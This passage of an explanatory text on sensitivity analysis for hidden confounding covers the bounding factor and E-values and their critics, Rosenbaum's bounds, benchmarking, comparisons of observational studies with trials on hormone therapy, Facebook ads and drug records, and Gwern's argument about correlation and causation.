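For fixed ρ and γ, this grows with f₁, so it is largest when every smoker carries the gene. Setting f₁ to 1 gives

R ≤ ργ / (ρ + γ − 1)

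The right-hand side is known as the bounding factor. A gene that is nine times as common among smokers and raises the risk ninefold has a bounding factor of 81 / 17, or 4.8, so it could not explain a ninefold risk after all. If ρ and γ are equal, both must be at least

R + √(R × (R − 1))

VanderWeele and Peng Ding named this number the E-value in 2017. For a ninefold risk it is 17.5. If one of the two ratios is below the E-value, the other must be above it for the confounder to explain the whole association.

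Ding and VanderWeele (2015) prove in *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* that the bound holds for any number of hidden confounders with any number of levels. In the general version, ρ is the largest ratio between the two groups' prevalences of any one level of the confounder, and γ is the largest ratio between the outcome risks at any two levels, among either the treated or the untreated. If the treatment also has an effect, the true risk ratio is at least the observed ratio divided by the bounding factor.

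They apply the method to a 1958 study by Cuyler Hammond and Daniel Horn, in which 397 of 78,954 smokers and 51 of 108,829 non-smokers had lung cancer. The risk ratio is 10.73 and the E-value is 20.95. At the lower end of the 95 per cent confidence interval, the ratio is 8.02 and the E-value is 15.52.

In the training example, 62 per cent of the people who took the course have a job, against 28 per cent of the others. The ratio is 2.21, so the E-value is 2.21 + √(2.21 × 1.21), or about 3.85. With 1,000 residents, the lower end of the confidence interval is 1.89, which has an E-value of 3.19. The table compares some possible confounders.

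| Confounder | Ratio with the course (ρ) | Ratio with jobs (γ) | Bounding factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving licence | 4 | 3 | 2.00 |
| Ambition, in the no-effect model | 9 | 2.79 | 2.33 |
| One that just reaches the E-value | 3.85 | 3.85 | 2.21 |
| One that passes both thresholds | 4 | 2.5 | 1.82 |

Licences cannot explain the whole association, since their bounding factor is 2.00 and the observed ratio is 2.21. The true ratio must be at least 2.21 / 2.00 = 1.11, and in the licence model it is 0.50 / 0.40 = 1.25. Ambition can explain the association, although its ratio with jobs is well below the E-value. The confounder in the last row cannot, because its bounding factor is too small, even though one of its ratios is above the E-value and the other is above 2.21. The bounding factor is therefore a better test than the E-value when there is some idea of both ratios.

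Studies with yes-or-no outcomes often report odds ratios, which approximate risk ratios only when the outcome is rare. Jobs are common in the town, and the odds ratio is 4.20. Using it directly in the formula would give an E-value of 7.9, twice the correct value. *Methodological Tutorial Series for Epidemiological Studies* recommends first taking the square root of the odds ratio when at least 15 per cent of people have the outcome. This gives an E-value of 3.5 for the town.

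Cornfield and colleagues also derived a rule for risk differences. If the treatment has no effect and the confounder has two levels, the observed risk difference equals the difference in the confounder's prevalence between the groups multiplied by the confounder's effect on the outcome. In the no-effect model, this is 0.8 × 0.425 = 0.34. Both factors must therefore be at least 0.34, and the larger must be at least √0.34, or 0.58. But Ding and VanderWeele showed in 2014 that these conditions weaken as the confounder gains more levels, whereas the conditions for ratios do not.

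### Disputes over E-values

In *Limitations and misinterpretations of E-values for sensitivity analyses of observational studies* (2019), John Ioannidis, Yuan Jin Tan and Manuel Blum object that the E-value is an almost linear function of the estimate and so adds no information. They also worry that automatic calculation gives researchers an excuse not to think about confounding. *A First Course in Causal Inference* calls the first point partially true, but replies that the E-value, unlike the risk ratio, measures how strong a confounder would need to be to explain away the estimate.

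Critics disagree about whether E-values make results look too robust or too fragile. Ioannidis and colleagues argue that dozens of weak confounders could together exceed a large E-value. Sander Greenland argues that a small E-value can make a result look more vulnerable to confounding than it is, because adjusting for strong confounders such as age and sex also removes much of the bias from unmeasured confounders associated with them.

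Sjölander and Greenland (2022) show in *Are E-values too optimistic or too pessimistic?* that E-values can be both. They used data on 288,253 Swedish cancer patients, some of whom had taken anti-inflammatory painkillers, and treated 14 recorded characteristics as the full set of confounders. The painkillers were associated with 1.24 times the risk of a later psychiatric diagnosis before adjustment for these characteristics and 1.15 times after. The unadjusted E-value was 1.79. Together, the 14 characteristics had a ρ of at least 9.9 and a γ of 261, both far above the E-value, yet they biased the ratio by only about 7 per cent. ρ and γ are so large because they compare the most extreme combinations of characteristics, however few patients have them. Dividing 1.24 by the bounding factor gives a lower limit of 0.13 for the true ratio, which is too low to be useful in practice.

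VanderWeele had already accepted part of this criticism. In *Developing best-practice guidelines for the reporting of E-values*, VanderWeele and Mathur (2020) deliberately give no cut-off for a large E-value, because what counts as large depends on the treatment, the outcome and the variables already adjusted for. They write that if three or four important confounders are known and unmeasured, the data are probably unsuitable for the question. They were responding to Blum, Tan and Ioannidis's review of 87 papers that reported E-values. Only 34 named a possible unmeasured confounder, and 33 gave no E-value for the confidence interval. But omitting E-values may be worse, since 52 of 69 comparison papers from the same journals did not discuss unmeasured confounding at all.

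An E-value is a threshold and does not give the probability that a confounder exceeds it. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) proposes calculating that probability. Like the Bayesian estimates of the effect of the course, the result depends on a prior that cannot be checked against the study's data.

### Rosenbaum's bounds

Paul Rosenbaum developed a method in 1987 for studies that match each treated person with a similar untreated one. Suppose researchers pair residents who took the course with residents who did not but have the same recorded characteristics. In 100 of the pairs, exactly one person has a job, and in 70 of those it is the person who took the course.

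If the course has no effect on anyone and there is no hidden confounding, each member of a pair is equally likely to be the one who took it. The count should then behave like the number of heads in 100 tosses of a fair coin, which almost never reaches 70.

Hidden confounding could make the coin unfair. Rosenbaum's Γ (gamma) is the largest factor by which hidden differences could multiply one person's odds of treatment relative to the other's. If Γ is 2, the person with the job could have had a chance of up to Γ / (1 + Γ) = 2/3 of being the one who took the course. If every pair has the worst-case chance for a given Γ, the probability of at least 70 heads is about 0.02 when Γ is 1.5 and about a quarter when Γ is 2. The result stops being significant at the usual 5 per cent level when Γ is around 1.6.

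*A First Course in Causal Inference* does the same with the LaLonde data, a standard dataset on a job training programme. The probability rises from 0.002 without hidden confounding to 0.011 at Γ = 1.1, and passes 0.05 at about Γ = 1.23. Quite weak hidden confounding could therefore explain the apparent benefit.

Γ limits only the link between the confounder and the treatment. The method is more cautious than one that limits both links, because it allows the confounder to predict the outcome perfectly. A study's small size can also lower its Γ, because the method accounts for chance as well as confounding.

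### Benchmarking

An E-value of 3.85 or a Γ of 1.6 means little without some idea of how strong confounders usually are. Benchmarking uses the measured variables as a guide. The researcher treats one of them as missing, calculates how strongly it is related to treatment and outcome given the others, and asks whether a hidden confounder is likely to be stronger. In *A First Course in Causal Inference*, Peng Ding calls this approach intuitive but knows of no formal justification for it.

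Carlos Cinelli and Chad Hazlett supplied one for linear regression in *Making Sense of Sensitivity* (2020). They rewrite the formula for omitted-variable bias in terms of two shares: the share of the variation in the treatment that the hidden confounder explains, and the share of the remaining variation in the outcome that it explains. Their robustness value is the size that both shares must reach to reduce the estimate to zero. If the treatment explains a share R² of the variation in the outcome, and f² = R² / (1 − R²), the robustness value is

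½ × [√(f⁴ + 4f²) − f²]

In the town, the course explains 11.7 per cent of the variation in jobs, so the robustness value is 30 per cent. Driving licences explain 36 per cent of the variation in who takes the course but only 12 per cent of the remaining variation in jobs. By the bias formula, adjusting for licences lowers the estimate from 0.34 to 0.10 but does not eliminate it.

Cinelli and Hazlett's main example is a survey of refugees from Darfur. People who had suffered violence directly scored 0.097 higher on a scale of support for peace that runs from 0 to 1. The robustness value of this estimate is 13.9 per cent. Gender was one of the strongest measured predictors, because the attackers targeted men and women differently. A hidden confounder as strong as gender would reduce the estimate to 0.075, and one three times as strong would reduce it to 0.030.

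They also show why dropping a measured variable can mislead. The usual regressions estimate the variable's link with the outcome among people with the same treatment. Treatment is a collider between the measured variable and the hidden confounder, so conditioning on treatment links the two and distorts the benchmark. Their formulas correct for this.

Benchmarking still relies on the assumption that the hidden confounder resembles the measured ones. This is reasonable if researchers set out to record the most important confounders, but less so if they recorded whatever was easy to get. The GRADE Working Group, which develops standards for rating medical evidence, has suggested a similar comparison for pooled studies. According to *How to report E-values for meta-analyses*, the group proposes comparing the E-value of the pooled estimate with a measured "reference confounder".

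### Hormone therapy and heart disease

When a randomised trial and an observational study address the same question, comparing their results can show how strong hidden confounding was in the observational study. The results may also differ because of chance, or because the people or the treatment differed, so each comparison has to separate these effects from confounding.

The best-known case is hormone therapy after the menopause. In the Nurses' Health Study, a large cohort of American nurses, current users of hormones had 0.61 times the rate of major coronary disease of women who had never used them, after adjustment for known risk factors (Francine Grodstein and colleagues, 2000). By 2000, a randomised trial in the Women's Health Initiative had assigned 16,608 women aged 50 to 79 to oestrogen plus progestin or a placebo. The researchers stopped the trial early in 2002. In the final analysis,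 the rate of coronary disease was 1.24 times as high with the hormones as with the placebo (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.54).

Hormone users tended to be wealthier and healthier than other women, so hidden confounding was an obvious possible explanation for their lower observed risk of heart disease. By the bounding factor, a confounder that turned a true ratio of 1.24 into 0.61 would need a ratio of about 3.5 with both hormone use and heart disease. If one of these ratios were smaller, the other would have to be larger.

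The studies also differed in timing. Most nurses who took hormones started around the menopause, whereas most women in the trial were at least ten years past it. The trial counted heart attacks from the first pill, and the excess was largest in the first year, when the rate was 1.81 times as high as in the placebo group. Many of the nurses who were current users had taken hormones for years, so the first year of use contributed little to the comparison.

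Miguel Hernán and colleagues reanalysed the nurses' data in 2008 as if they came from a series of trials. In each period, they compared women who had just started hormones with women who had not. The ratio was 1.42 for the first two years and 0.96 over the whole follow-up. It was 0.84 for women who started within ten years of the menopause and 1.12 for the others. Hernán and colleagues concluded that time since menopause and length of follow-up could largely explain the discrepancy. Their intervals are wide, however (0.92 to 2.20 for the first two years), so a good deal of confounding could remain undetected.

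A second comparison holds more of the setting constant, because the Women's Health Initiative also followed women who were not in the trial. Ross Prentice and colleagues analysed 53,054 of these women in 2005. When they adjusted only for age, the ratios for heart disease, stroke and blood clots were 39 to 48 per cent lower than in the trial. After they also adjusted for other measured confounders and for time since starting hormones, the two sets of results were similar, except for some difference in stroke. Confounding contributed to the gap, but much of that confounding came from variables the researchers had recorded.

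### Advertising on Facebook

Online advertising gives a cleaner test. Facebook can randomly choose which users are eligible to see a campaign. Some eligible users never see the advertisement, for example because they rarely log in. The experiment compares all eligible users with all ineligible users. An observational analyst would instead compare the eligible users who saw the advertisement with those who did not, and adjust for their characteristics. Both estimates concern the same people, campaign and period, and the samples are very large, so confounding is the main remaining explanation for a large gap between them.

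Brett Gordon, Florian Zettelmeyer and colleagues made this comparison for 15 campaigns in 2019, using about 500 million observations. The observational estimates often differed from the experimental results, and were mostly too high, even after adjustment for detailed data on users' demographics and behaviour. In half of the campaigns, every method's estimate of the increase in purchases was off by a factor of three.

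Gordon, Robert Moakler and Zettelmeyer repeated the exercise in *Close Enough?* (2023), with 663 experiments and more than 5,000 recorded characteristics per user. They tried propensity score matching and double machine learning, which uses flexible models to predict both treatment and outcome. The table shows the median estimated increase from the advertisements under each approach.

| Outcome | Experiment | Double machine learning | Matching |
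|---|---|---|---|
| Early steps, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Intermediate steps | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Late steps, such as buying | 5% | 24% | 64% |

The direction of the bias makes sense, because the platform shows advertisements to people who are online a lot and likely to respond. Adjusting for thousands of variables did not fully correct for that selection. Few medical treatments are given to people because a system predicts that they will have the outcome, so the size of these errors may not carry over to other fields.

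### Drug trials and insurance records

The RCT-DUPLICATE project tested whether insurance records could reproduce the results of drug trials. Shirley Wang, Sebastian Schneeweiss and colleagues published its results for 32 trials in 2023. For each trial, they wrote a protocol that copied its entry criteria, treatments and outcomes as closely as the records allowed, and then compared patients who had started each drug. Across the 32 pairs, the observational and trial estimates correlated at 0.82. In about two thirds of the pairs, the observational estimate fell within the trial's 95 per cent confidence interval.

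Some disagreement is due to chance alone. If someone repeated a trial exactly, with the same number of patients, the second estimate would fall within the first one's interval only about 83 per cent of the time.

Differences in design account for much of the rest. The correlation was 0.93 for the 16 trials that the records could imitate closely and 0.53 for the other 16. In the first group, almost nine in ten estimates fell within the trial's interval, about as many as if the trials had been repeated. Wang and colleagues made this split after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the overall figures. Rachel Heyard and colleagues (2024) later traced most of the variation to a few features of the trials, such as starting treatment in hospital, where insurance records do not show it, or making patients stop their previous drugs.

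Hidden confounding therefore seems to have been modest in these studies, but the project chose favourable cases, mostly comparisons between two drugs for the same condition, whose users tend to be alike. Pearce (2023) warns in *Are Target Trial Emulations the Gold Standard for Observational Studies* that imitating a trial does not help when confounding is intractable, and argues that other kinds of study can then give more valid answers.

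### Diet and supplements

Nutrition research has a poor reputation for confounding because people who eat well differ from others in many ways. Julia Stadelmaier and colleagues (2025) matched individual nutrition trials with cohort studies of similar people, diets and outcomes, which gave 64 pairs with more than four million participants. For 54 of the pairs, they divided one study's risk ratio by the other's. The pooled average was 1.00 (confidence interval 0.91 to 1.10), so the cohorts did not on average find more benefit or harm than the trials.

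This is evidence against a bias that runs in one direction across the field. It is weaker evidence that any given cohort study was right, because errors in opposite directions cancel in an average. Stadelmaier and colleagues rated only a fifth of the pairs as more or less identical in their participants, diets and outcomes, and differences within the other pairs may have masked or offset confounding. They judged almost half of the cohort studies to be at high risk of bias, mainly because of poor control for confounders.

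### Gwern's argument

The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues in the essay *Why Correlation Usually ≠ Causation* that researchers should expect confounding as the norm. The argument runs as follows:

1. In large datasets, almost every variable is correlated with almost every other.
2. When researchers test the causal claims that correlations suggest, most interventions turn out to have little or no effect.
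3. Both facts would follow if variables belong to large causal networks in which two variables are far more often linked indirectly, for example by a common cause, than by a chain of arrows from one to the other.
4. So the probability that a given correlation is causal is low to begin with, and lower in fields with larger networks.

Reichenbach's common-cause explanation of a correlation covers every variable that could cause both of the correlated variables, and the number of such variables grows with the size of the network. Gwern suggests that people usually treat this explanation as about as likely as each of the other two, in which one of the correlated variables causes the other.

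If one cause has ten effects, the 11 variables form 55 pairs. All the pairs are correlated, but only the ten that include the cause are causal. With 100 effects, 100 of the 5,050 pairs are causal, or about 2 per cent.

Gwern asked Ilya Shpitser, whose work on identification appears in earlier sections, to comment. Shpitser agreed that a network has many more paths that can carry an association than paths whose arrows all point the same way. He added that two variables often have a weak causal link and a much stronger link through an unobserved common cause, so the effect is real but hard to find.

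Counting paths does not settle how many pairs are causal. In a chain of 11 variables, each causing the next, all 55 pairs are correlated and all 55 are causal. The same is true of the densest possible network, where every variable directly causes all the later ones. The conclusion therefore requires many common causes with separate effects, not just many arrows. Gwern admits having no proof that correlations outnumber causal relationships as networks grow, and doubting the claim.

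The count also treats all pairs alike, but researchers don't choose treatments and outcomes at random, and they know that an outcome cannot cause an earlier treatment. It doesn't measure the size of the bias either. Gwern accepts that a strong correlation is more likely to be causal than a weak one, which is close to Cornfield's reasoning.

The evidence from trials is mixed. Gwern cites a 1987 study in which Thomas Fraker and Rebecca Maynard compared regression estimates with experimental results for job programmes. None of the 12 estimates for one programme was reasonably close to the experimental result, and only four of 12 were for another. The Facebook experiments also fit Gwern's argument. But Gwern's claim that even the best correlational research predicts trial results barely better than a coin flip does not fit the correlation of 0.82 in RCT-DUPLICATE. Richard MacLehose and colleagues,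 quoted by Sjölander and Greenland, describe calculating E-values for unsuspected confounders as "an exercise in unwarranted paranoia". They argue that epidemiology has no history of plausible associations being completely refuted by such confounders.

Gwern also proposes estimating the share of correlations that are causal separately for each field. The results above support separate estimates more than a single low figure, since adjustment worked far better for comparisons of similar drugs than for advertisements aimed at likely buyers.
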